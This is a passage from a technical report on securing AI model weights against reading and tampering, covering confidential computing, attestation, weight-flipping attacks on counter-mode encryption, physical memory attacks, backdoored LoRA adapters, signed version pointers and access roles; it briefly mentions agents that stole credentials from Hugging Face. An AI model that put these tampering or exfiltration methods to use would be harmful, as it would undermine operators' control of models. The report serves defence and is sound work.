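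Changes like the one to cuBLAS need a different check, since the weights are still correct. The operator could also hash the GPU's program code, if the driver allows access to it. A simpler method is to send the model a few fixed prompts at regular intervals and compare its answers with those recorded earlier. This would quickly expose a fault that cut accuracy to 0, but would probably miss a backdoor activated by an unusual trigger.

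## Can hardware protect weights from the machine's own administrator?

Hardware can stop an administrator from reading or changing weights through software, but researchers have defeated the main designs with cheap equipment attached to a server's memory. The most developed approach is confidential computing, in which the processor and GPU set aside an area that the host's kernel can't access. A remote service releases the weights' decryption key only after checking what software is running in that area.

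Ordinary operating-system protections can't protect weights from the machine's administrator, because they all depend on the kernel and the administrator chooses the kernel. An administrator can start the machine with a modified kernel that skips any of the usual checks, from file permissions to fs-verity. Requiring signed start-up software makes this harder, but the machine's owner can usually turn off the signature check.

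Reading the weights may take even less effort. In *TESSERA*, Naskar (2026) loaded three small models onto an Nvidia Jetson AGX Xavier, a compact computer whose processor and GPU share one memory. A separate program with administrator rights then copied every weight exactly, without exploiting any flaw.

### Loading a model that the host can't read

A trusted execution environment is an area that hardware isolates from the rest of the machine, including its administrator. On cloud servers, it is usually a confidential virtual machine. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP encrypt its memory and keep out the host, which is the software that runs all the virtual machines on a server. Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs can become part of the protected area.

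Suppose a company wants to run the 16 GB example model on a cloud provider's server without letting the provider's staff see the weights. Based on Nvidia's *Architecture Summary* and the white paper by Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, the load would go roughly as follows:

1. The company encrypts the weights and prepares an image of the virtual machine, which includes the runtime. The provider receives both but not the key to the weights.
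2. The provider starts the virtual machine. The processor records digests of the software it starts with, and the GPU runs only firmware that Nvidia has signed.
3. The GPU driver inside the virtual machine and the firmware on the GPU agree on a secret key for their messages.
4. The GPU signs a report on its firmware and settings. The processor supplies similar evidence about the virtual machine, and a verification service compares all of it with known good values. This is attestation.
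5. If the evidence passes, a key service sends the decryption key to the virtual machine.
6. The virtual machine decrypts the weights. The GPU can't read the virtual machine's private memory, so the driver encrypts the weights again and puts them in a shared area called a bounce buffer. The GPU fetches them, checks that nobody has changed them and decrypts them into its own protected memory.

The GPU signs its report with a private key that Nvidia fuses into each chip during manufacturing. According to Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, neither software nor firmware can read this key. A key service can therefore avoid a weakness of CryptoTensors' access rules, which relied on what a loader reported about itself. One tested configuration in Nvidia's *Reference Implementations* uses products from the security company Fortanix for attestation and key release.

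Attestation usually happens once, at start-up, so it can't detect later changes to the weights. It may not cover the weights even at start-up, because they arrive separately from the virtual machine's image. The runtime should check a signature or authentication tag when it decrypts them.

Nvidia advertises 98% of normal performance with these protections on. In its tests of a 397-billion-parameter model, throughput fell by 1.0% to 7.5%, and only 2 of the 14 results reached 98%. Even the largest drop was smaller than the 10–20% delay that *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) cites from earlier studies.

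### Which administrators does it keep out?

According to Nvidia's *Trust & Threat Model*, this setup prevents a host administrator from reading the virtual machine's memory. The document also lists threats the setup doesn't prevent, including flaws in the runtime, physical attacks, side channels (clues such as timing or power use) and a compromised administrator of the key service. The provider can still switch the machine off.

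Confidential computing therefore moves trust from the people who run the server to the people who run the key service, and it achieves little if the same person runs both.

AI developers worried about their own staff need to choose the configuration carefully. In one that Nvidia offers to AI labs with dedicated servers, the lab's "host software and administrators remain trusted". This protects the weights from the data centre's owner but not from a rogue employee of the lab. A confidential virtual machine, with separate people running its key service, is a better fit.

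### Which copies are encrypted, and which are also protected from changes?

Jain and colleagues report that Nvidia's confidential mode leaves weights unencrypted in HBM, because decrypting them at every access would be too slow. The GPU instead blocks outside access to that memory. Some other Nvidia cards do use memory encryption. The RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell, for example, encrypts traffic between the GPU and its external memory chips, according to Nvidia's release notes.

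| Where the weights are | Encrypted? | Protected from changes? |
|---|---|---|
| Main memory of a confidential virtual machine | Yes | From the host's software; much less from someone with access to the memory modules |
| Link between processor and GPU | Yes | Yes, by a tag on each message |
| GPU memory, Hopper and Blackwell cards with HBM | No | By access control only |
| GPU memory, RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell | Yes | Nvidia's release notes mention only encryption |
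| Links between GPUs, Hopper eight-GPU mode | No | Nvidia describes no check |
| Links between GPUs, Blackwell | Yes | Yes, according to Jain and colleagues |

To protect main memory, Nertney and Mandakolathur recommend AMD's SEV-SNP over the older version because SEV-SNP guards against changes by the host. But Daily Security Review's *TEE.Fail Attack Undermines Confidential Computing on Intel, AMD, and NVIDIA CPUs* reports that recent designs have no built-in way to detect altered data or old data put back in its place.

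Some information remains visible even on the encrypted links. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a 2026 security review of Nvidia's GPU mode, describes a message queue between the driver and the GPU that encrypts the messages but not the data that organises them. Nvidia claims in *Confidential AI Solutions* that its newer Vera Rubin NVL72 system has one protected area covering 72 GPUs, 36 processors and the links between them.

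### Why encryption alone doesn't stop tampering

Someone can change encrypted weights without being able to read them. AES counter mode, a common way to encrypt large files, shows this most clearly. It uses a key and a counter to generate a stream of random-looking bits, K, and combines the stream with the data, P, by an operation called exclusive or (⊕). This gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they match. Applying the same stream again recovers the data:

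C = P ⊕ K, so C ⊕ K = P

If an attacker flips a set of bits, D, in the encrypted data C, decryption gives:

(C ⊕ D) ⊕ K = P ⊕ D

The attacker has flipped the same bits in the weights without needing the key. The table shows this for the five exponent bits of a float16 weight of 0.5, using an arbitrary key stream.

| Stage | Bits |
|---|---|
| Original exponent | 01110 |
| Key stream | 10011 |
| Encrypted exponent | 11101 |
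| After the attacker flips the first bit | 01101 |
| Decrypted exponent | 11110 |

The weight is now 32,768, just as if Rowhammer had flipped the bit in unencrypted memory. An attacker who knows the original weights can choose the new values exactly. An attacker could know them if the encrypted model is mostly the same as a public one.

Nvidia encrypts data between the processor and the GPU with AES-GCM, which is counter mode plus a tag that lets the GPU reject altered data. Nertney and Mandakolathur acknowledge that encryption alone can't stop changes, but say an attacker would be very unlikely to get a predictable result. That claim is too optimistic for counter mode without a tag.

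Intel and AMD encrypt main memory with a different mode, AES-XTS. Changing one encrypted bit in this mode scrambles a whole 16-byte block, which holds eight 2-byte weights. An attacker can't easily choose the new values but can still ruin the model.

### Tessera: decrypting weights on the way to the accelerator

Counter mode is useful for weights because hardware can prepare the key stream before the data arrives. Naskar's Tessera design uses this on phones and other small devices whose main processor shares memory with an AI accelerator. The weights stay encrypted in the shared memory. An encryption engine on the accelerator's path to that memory decrypts them 64 bytes at a time into the accelerator's internal memory, which the main processor can't read. Before another program can use the accelerator, the hardware erases the decrypted weights, which would take an estimated 5 to 10 microseconds.

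Each device has its own private key fused into the chip. The developer encrypts the model's key for one device and ties it to one approved app, so a thief can't use the files on another device or in another app.

Naskar measured three existing systems to estimate the chip's speed. Generating the key stream for 64 bytes took 4 to 17 nanoseconds, while fetching data from memory took 39 to 72, so the encryption could finish during the fetch. From this, Naskar projects a speed of 22.1 GB per second, 98.4% of the maximum. Nobody has built the chip, and Naskar describes the modelled speeds as idealised upper bounds.

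Two parts of the paper are less convincing. Naskar claims that existing memory encryption can move 32 times as much data as Tessera. This assumes that it must fetch a whole 4 KB page to decrypt a small part, but AMD's and Intel's engines work on 16-byte blocks. Tessera's key stream also depends on where each block sits in physical memory, and Naskar doesn't explain how a developer could know that location when encrypting the file.

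Naskar calls the lack of tamper detection the most important gap to close before anyone uses the design in a product. The proposed solution would give each 64-byte block a tag and build a Merkle tree over the tags, with the root stored in the device's secure processor. A mismatch would stop the transfer before the altered weights reached the accelerator. Naskar hasn't designed this in detail or estimated its speed, and the 98.4% figure doesn't include it.

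Storing the tags could be expensive. With a 16-byte tag for every 64 bytes, the example model would need:

16 GB ÷ 64 × 16 = 4 GB of tags

One tag per 4 KB would take up only about 63 MB, but the engine would have to fetch the whole 4 KB to check any part of it.

A model that never changes may not need the tree, because the tree mainly stops someone from restoring an older block, and a fixed model has no older blocks. If each tag also covers the block's address, and each version of the model has its own key, the tags alone would expose an altered or moved block.

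### A loader for small devices

Thistle, which makes security software for connected devices, documents a loader that uses Arm's TrustZone, a hardware feature many of these devices already have. TrustZone divides a processor into a normal side, which runs Linux, and a secure side with its own small operating system. The loader passes the encrypted model to a program on the secure side, which decrypts it with a key that Linux can't read. The decrypted weights go into a buffer that a Linux kernel module guards. A program can map this buffer as read-only if it has an approved signature.

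TrustZone therefore protects the key, but the decrypted weights still depend on the Linux kernel. Thistle warns that a privileged attacker can bypass the signature check entirely unless the device also has these five protections:

- **Secure boot**, so that the device starts only signed software.
- **Forced module signing**, so that the kernel rejects unsigned add-on code.
- **Kernel lockdown in confidentiality mode**, which keeps even administrators from reading kernel memory.
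- **The strictest setting for *ptrace***, a Linux debugging interface, so that programs can't use it to inspect each other.
- **dm-verity** on the system's storage volume.

With all five in place, an administrator has no ordinary way to reach the weights, although a kernel flaw could still expose them. The loader uses counter mode, and Thistle doesn't mention an authentication tag, so the encrypted model should have its own signature or be on the volume that dm-verity protects.

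### Checking a model by its power use

An administrator who controls a device's software can make the device report that nothing has changed. *Michscan* (Paul and Zuzak, 2025) avoids this problem by measuring how much power a chip uses while it runs a model. Different weights cause slightly different patterns of power use.

They tested four small networks for recognising images or spoken words, on a microcontroller of the kind found in sensors and wearable devices. For each network, they recorded 500 runs of the unaltered model on the same input and kept one recording as a template. To check the model later, they ran that input again several times, filtered out noise and tested whether the new recordings matched the template as closely as the old ones did.

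The table shows how many results out of 100 were correct. The ranges cover the four networks.

| Recordings per check | Backdoor, whole model retrained | Last layer retrained on false labels | Four weights changed | Unaltered model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 59–84 | 43–77 | 9–27 | 23–74 |
| 5 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

With five recordings, Michscan correctly classified all 1,200 altered and 400 unaltered cases. In a separate test on one network, it detected every single-bit change.

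The results with three recordings cast some doubt on this perfect score. Paul and Zuzak set the threshold so that an unaltered model should cause a false alarm no more than once in 100,000 checks. A sound test with that threshold would rarely give false alarms however few recordings it used, but theirs flagged 26 to 77 of every 100 unaltered cases when it used three. They note that their statistical test needs at least five samples. That may fully explain the false alarms, but other researchers should repeat the experiment before anyone relies on its results.

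Michscan also can't tell tampering from a failing component, and each device needs its own template. Cloud customers can't use it because providers don't give them detailed enough power readings. An attacker who could fit both the original and the altered model on the chip could run the original whenever the test input appeared, although Paul and Zuzak assume these chips are too small to hold several programs.

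### When the administrator can open the machine

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix disclosed TEE.fail, a physical attack on confidential computing. They placed a small device between a memory module and its slot and recorded the encrypted traffic. The parts cost under $1,000, according to SecurityWeek. Schneier (2025) writes in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that the attacker also has to compromise the operating system's kernel, but a server's own administrator can easily do this.

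The attack works because AES-XTS always encrypts the same data at the same address to the same ciphertext, so an observer can recognise repeated values. The researchers, quoted by The Hacker News (2025), say they extracted secret attestation keys from fully updated machines and used them to run AI workloads on Nvidia GPUs without any of the protections. In the cloud example, the key service would receive valid evidence and send the key to an unprotected machine, where the provider's staff could copy the weights.

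Two slightly earlier attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM, used similar devices but worked only on older DDR4 memory. TEE.fail works on DDR5, which current servers use.

Intel and AMD published advisories, but SC Media reports that neither company plans to fix the problem. Nvidia's position is less consistent. Nertney and Mandakolathur's white paper, published two months before TEE.fail, excludes "sophisticated physical attacks", but its goals include preventing leaks through devices on the memory connection. *Trust & Threat Model* excludes all physical attacks. A model's owner should therefore assume that whoever has physical control of the server may be able to get the weights.

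Researchers have also broken these protections with software alone. Unmitigated Risk's timeline of attacks includes CacheWarp (2023), the first software attack to defeat SEV-SNP's protection against changes, and HyperTheft (2024), which extracted model weights by observing patterns in encrypted memory. Manufacturers can often fix such flaws with an update, but weaknesses in the encryption built into the processor are harder to fix this way.

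Jain and colleagues object that someone who probes the GPU or bypasses its firmware could read the unencrypted weights in HBM, even in confidential mode. They didn't demonstrate this, and their tests used L40S cards, which have GDDR6 memory rather than HBM. HBM sits inside the same package as the GPU, so probing it is probably harder than fitting a device into a memory slot.

The CloakLM defence moves a model's 2 MB pages to random positions in GPU memory. Its developers rebuilt up to 11 GB of a Llama model from a raw copy of normally arranged memory in about eight hours, but couldn't rebuild even a 64 MB model in that time when CloakLM was used. Shuffling the pages took about 1.5 seconds per GPU and had no measurable effect on response speed afterwards.

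The CloakLM paper tests only one way to put the pages back in order, which is to try arrangements until the model gives a known correct answer. If the secret model is a fine-tuned version of an open one, an attacker could probably match many pages to the public weights instead. CloakLM also relies on a trusted operating system and drivers on the host. An administrator who controls them can look up where each page went, so CloakLM doesn't protect the weights from the administrator, as confidential computing tries to do.

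### Weights built into the chip

A manufacturer could make the weights impossible to overwrite by building them into the chip, either in read-only memory whose contents are part of the chip's physical pattern or in the wiring of the circuits that do the arithmetic. No program could change them, whatever its privileges, because the chip would have no means of writing to them. Rowhammer wouldn't work either, because it disturbs stored electric charge and these weights wouldn't be stored as charge.

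Chips already hold small fixed values, such as the signing key in an Nvidia GPU. A model's weights are far larger, so storing them the same way would take up a great deal of chip area.

Even if a chip's weights are fixed, an administrator could change the responses users get by altering the chat template or sending their requests to another chip with a different model. The weights also might not stay secret. The chip may allow software to read them, and a well-equipped laboratory could examine their physical pattern, although recovering billions of weights this way would be slow and expensive.

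The main drawback is that the developer can't correct the model. If someone finds a backdoor after manufacturing, it stays in every chip until the owner replaces the hardware. Even an ordinary improvement to the model requires new chips. A manufacturer could add some writable memory for an adapter, a small set of extra weights that adjusts the model's behaviour. But an attacker who could write to that memory could also change the model's behaviour, so the adapter would need the same protection as the weights of any other model.

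## How can weights be updated without leaving them open to tampering?

Operators can keep every published model file read-only and still update the model. Each update becomes a new file, and servers check a small separate record to find which file to load. Anyone who can change that record can control the model without editing any weights. Some servers also accept new weights while they run, and their safety depends mainly on who can send those weights.

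Several processes have a legitimate reason to produce new weights:

- Training jobs save checkpoints so that they can resume after a crash.
- Fine-tuning starts from a finished model and produces a changed one.
- Adapter training leaves the model as it is and produces a small extra file.
- Reinforcement learning, which trains a model on its own scored attempts at tasks, repeatedly sends new weights to the servers that generate those attempts.
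- An emergency rollback brings back an earlier version when the current one turns out to be faulty.

Only the live updates in reinforcement learning have to overwrite weights that a server is using. The other kinds of update can all work without changing a published file.

### New versions and a pointer

In the usual design, a writer saves new weights as a new file and names it by its digest. A model with several files can be named by the digest of the manifest that lists them. The operator then changes a pointer, a short record that names the version to load. The pointer can be a symbolic link or a label such as "latest" on a model hub.

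A running server keeps its old version until it reloads, which avoids the mixture of old and new weights that overwriting a mapped file can cause. A loader can also detect any later edit to the file by recomputing the digest and comparing it with the one in the file's name. The digest doesn't reveal edits if the loader skips this check.

Rolling back means pointing to the earlier version again, which takes seconds if that version still exists. Keeping ten versions of the 16 GB example model takes 160 GB. The operator has to restrict deletion as well as writing, because an intruder could prevent a rollback by deleting the old versions. Many storage services can lock a file against overwriting and deletion until a set date.

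### Whoever changes the pointer chooses the model

If the weight files are well protected, the pointer becomes the easier target. It may be less than 100 bytes, and changing it can replace the model on every server. The swap at Prime Intellect had a similar effect, though the company didn't say in its disclosure that a pointer was involved.

Anyone who can change the pointer to the current weights can also change the digest that servers check them against, so the pointer record needs a signature made with a key that the attacker doesn't have. An attacker could still replay an old signed record to bring back a version with a known fault. A release number in the record prevents this if each server stores the highest number it has accepted and rejects anything lower.

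Suppose release 6 works well and release 7 is faulty. To roll back, the operator signs release 8, which names the same digest as release 6. The servers accept release 8 because its number is higher than 7, but they reject the record for release 6 if an attacker replays it.

An attacker could also block new records so that servers keep running the faulty release. An expiry date in each record limits how long this can go unnoticed. It also helps when a server has been rebuilt from scratch and has lost its stored value for the highest release number. But the operator has to keep signing new records, and a missed renewal could stop healthy servers from loading their model.

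### One base model with many adapters

Adapters let many users share one read-only base model while each has their own version of its behaviour. The most common kind is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. For a matrix of base weights, W, it stores two thin matrices, A and B, whose product has the same shape as W. The model then behaves as if its weights were:

W + BA

The runtime can compute the two parts separately and add the results, so it never has to write to W. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. With a typical inner size of 16, A and B together contain 131,072 weights, about 0.8% as many as W.

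Red Hat's *LoRA backdoor threat* (2026) reports that an adapter is usually 1–2% of the model's size. If twenty customers each have a 160 MB adapter, the example model and all its adapters fit in 19.2 GB, while twenty separate models would take 320 GB. SGLang's *LoRA Serving* describes how this open-source program for running language models can apply different adapters to different requests in the same batch.

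The base weights can stay read-only while an adapter changes how the model behaves. If a base weight is 0.5 and the adapter contributes −0.8, the model computes with −0.3, but every check of the base still shows 0.5. Small adapters are enough for some kinds of tampering. The editing method behind PoisonGPT changes one matrix by adding the product of one column and one row. In GPT-J-6B, an adapter with the same effect would need 20,480 numbers, or about 41 KB at 2 bytes each.

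Red Hat warns that teams share adapters through hubs, storage buckets and container images without the checks they apply to ordinary software. Its claim that "nobody" scans or signs them is probably too strong, and the company sells a platform meant to reduce the problem. But an operator who signs only the base model still leaves adapters open to tampering. A signed release should list the exact base model and adapter, along with their accompanying files, because an adapter trained for one base can behave unpredictably on another, even if both are genuine.

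Adapter names are also pointers. An example in SGLang's guide unloads an adapter and loads a different one under the same name, so later requests for that name get the new weights. NVIDIA's *LoRA Adapters* describes a server that fetches adapters from a local file, cloud storage or Hugging Face and caches them. The cached copies also need protection, since altering one could change the model's behaviour without changing the source.

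### Why some servers accept weights while they run

The versioned design is slow for reinforcement learning. After each round of training, the servers that generate attempts need the new weights. Until the weights arrive, those servers sit idle or use outdated ones. LMSYS's *Updating 1T parameters in seconds* (2026) compares several ways to update a model with a trillion parameters. Transferring the weights through disk takes several minutes, broadcasting them from the training machines takes about 50 seconds, and sending each part directly to the machine that needs it takes about 7 seconds.

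The faster methods leave no file to sign or inspect. Checking the weights on arrival is possible but could cancel much of the time they save. At 2 bytes per weight, the model is 2 TB, and hashing it in one stream at the slowest speed Gan and Ghodsi measured would take about 100 minutes. Splitting the hashing among the GPUs that hold the model would make it far faster.

SGLang recommends updating from disk where availability matters most, because the saved checkpoint remains the authoritative copy. vLLM's *Weight Transfer* lists one method that installs immutable published versions, so the versioned design is compatible with live updates.

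Both programs let the trainer attach a version label to the weights. If an update arrives while the model is writing an answer, SGLang can report which version produced each part. This helps with debugging, but both programs also let a caller change the label without changing the weights, so only a digest of the weights would confirm that the label is correct.

If an update to vLLM fails, the model is left partly reloaded, but the server still passes its health check. The operator has to send the complete update again before using the model. SGLang's engine for image and video models instead reloads the original weights if any part of an update fails, which works only if the original files are still there and unaltered.

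### Who can replace the weights in vLLM and SGLang?

The two programs protect these features differently, and neither protects all of them well.

| Feature | Default | Who can use it once it is on |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM, loading adapters | Off; needs two settings | Anyone with the ordinary API key |
| vLLM, replacing weights over HTTP | Documentation disagrees | Anyone who can reach the server |
| vLLM, control through gRPC | Off | Anyone who can reach its port |
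| SGLang, loading adapters | Needs adapter support turned on | Guide mentions no separate key |
| SGLang, replacing weights | Refused until the operator sets an admin key | Holders of the admin key |
| SGLang-Omni, replacing weights | No key required | Anyone who can reach the server, unless the operator sets a key |

vLLM's developers are frank about the risk of loading adapters into a running server. vLLM's *Security* calls it "not a secure operation" and advises operators to let only trusted administrators use it. The guide to adapters from vLLM rules it out in production except in an isolated, fully trusted environment. The API key gives less protection than it appears to, because customers use the same key to send prompts. If an operator turns the feature on and does nothing else, any customer with the key can load an adapter.

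Replacing the whole model may not require a key. The security guide lists vLLM's weight-update interface among those that the API key doesn't cover. The weight-transfer guide and a May post by vLLM (2026) say the interface exists only in development mode, which the security guide prohibits in production. But the security guide lists the interface separately from the development-mode ones, which suggests it is available without that mode. Operators should test their own version instead of relying on either description.

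vLLM's recommended protection is a reverse proxy, a program that stands in front of the server and forwards only approved kinds of request. This also helps if the key check itself fails. Red Hat (2026) recorded a flaw in vLLM from version 0.3.0 until the fix in 0.22.0 that let callers use the API without the key. A proxy wouldn't protect the links between machines, which vLLM treats as insecure by default. They need an isolated network, because PyTorch's communication system neither encrypts messages nor checks who is connecting.

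SGLang's rule is better. Its server refuses requests to replace weights until the operator sets an admin key. The ordinary key doesn't unlock these requests, so permission to use the model is separate from permission to change it. SGLang's *Native API* confirms the rule for updates from disk. However, SGLang's *RL Admin Control* says that the admin features of SGLang-Omni, a related product, need no key by default, for compatibility with older software.

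SGLang's code has also had serious flaws in these features. On 30 July 2026, CERT/CC published six, most of which an attacker could exploit without logging in. Two of them, one in loading adapters and one in updating weights from disk, involved pickle data and let attackers run code on the server, so a feature meant only to change the weights could give an attacker control of the machine. In September 2025, INCIBE's *CVE-2025-10164* (2025) had described a similar weakness in another of SGLang's weight-update features.

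Another flaw let outsiders make the server send out all the model's weights if the operator had set no keys. A further flaw could reveal API keys to outsiders if the operator had set only the admin key, so following the advice on admin keys wasn't enough by itself. CERT/CC listed no patches at the time and had been unable to coordinate with the maintainers, although the maintainers had begun to replace pickle. It recommended keeping the server off untrusted networks, disabling unused features and turning off the setting that allows pickle messages.

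Operators can avoid most of these risks by using separate servers for training and for customers. Training servers can accept live updates on an isolated network, while public servers load finished, signed versions and have the update features turned off.

### INTELLECT-2's checksums

An isolated network isn't an option when strangers supply the computers. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes how Prime Intellect trained a 32-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning, with help from machines around the world that anyone could contribute. The contributors' machines, called workers, generated the model's attempts at tasks, and trusted machines used those attempts to update the weights.

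Each new checkpoint was about 64 GB, at 2 bytes per weight. The training machines split it into pieces and sent them to relay servers. Each worker downloaded the pieces, joined them, computed the SHA-256 digest of the whole checkpoint, and compared it with a reference value from the training machines. If they didn't match, the worker discarded the checkpoint and waited for the next one, since a second download would probably finish too late to be useful.

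This check reliably catches damaged downloads and missing pieces. It offers much less protection against a hostile relay, because the reference value travelled through the same relay servers as the weights. Someone who controlled a relay could replace both, and they would still match for a worker that used only that relay. Jaghouar and colleagues call the relays trusted and don't mention a signature on the reference value when they describe the check.

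If the training machines signed the value, workers would not have to trust the relays with it. Workers would need the matching public key in advance, and the signature would add less than a kilobyte to a 64 GB download. The project already used signatures to prove that a worker's invitation to join was genuine.

A second check would probably have limited the damage from a hostile relay. Workers sent back fingerprints of the model's internal calculations, and trusted validators repeated some of the work to check whether the fingerprints matched. Altered weights should have produced different results, which the validators would have rejected. The run would then have lost time, and honest workers might have been penalised for using weights they had no reason to doubt.

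Prime Intellect also considered letting workers pass pieces of the model to one another, with a check on each piece, which a Merkle tree could provide. It decided against this because sharing would have exposed workers' network addresses to each other, making attacks possible. None of these checks would keep a model secret, since every worker received a full copy. That was acceptable for INTELLECT-2 because Prime Intellect published the weights anyway.

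### Which people can read or replace the weights?

Many employees at a company with secret weights have some reason to work with them. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's approach, which starts from least privilege, meaning that people get access only when they need it and only for as long as they do. Staff have to prove their identity with more than a password, for example with a physical security key. A dedicated team monitors who has access and how they use it, looking for unusual behaviour and for permissions it can remove.

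Time limits matter because people who change projects rarely ask to have their old access removed. They also limit how long stolen credentials are useful, such as those the agents took from Hugging Face in July 2026. Shah and colleagues propose applying access control to AI systems too, treating a model as a potentially untrustworthy insider. An AI agent that helps with training should therefore get its own limited account rather than a copy of an engineer's.

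Shah and colleagues also aim to reduce the number of people who can access weights unilaterally. They suggest building secure interfaces that let researchers do their normal work without handling the files. When someone does need the files, the company can require a second person to approve the request.

Two-person approval helps protect weight updates from tampering. One person proposes the digest of the new weight file, another approves it, and the servers accept the pointer to the new weights only if it has both signatures. The second person can't inspect billions of weights, so they should compare the digest with the one recorded when the model passed its tests. If they approve whatever a colleague sends, the rule protects against a stolen key but not against a dishonest colleague.

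Reading weights and replacing them are separate permissions, and few roles need both. Choosing a version requires only its digest, so the people who approve releases don't need permission to copy the model.

| Role | Read the weights? | Add a new version? | Choose which version runs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training or fine-tuning job | Yes | Yes | No |
| Serving program | Yes | No | No |
| Researcher | Through an interface | By starting a training job | No |
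| Release approvers | No | No | Yes, two together |
| Engineer on call | No | No | Only a return to an approved version |
| Customer with an adapter | No | Own adapter only | Own adapter only |

The engineer on call is an exception to the two-person rule because waiting for a second signature at night could leave a harmful model running. Two people can approve fallback versions in advance, so the engineer can switch to one of them without a second signature. The list of fallbacks should be short because someone who steals the engineer's key could switch to the worst version on it.

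These divisions must also cover the serving program's code. Someone who can install a new version of that program can make it copy the weights, ignore the signatures or load a different model, regardless of what the table allows. Changes to the code therefore need the same two approvals as changes to the pointer.
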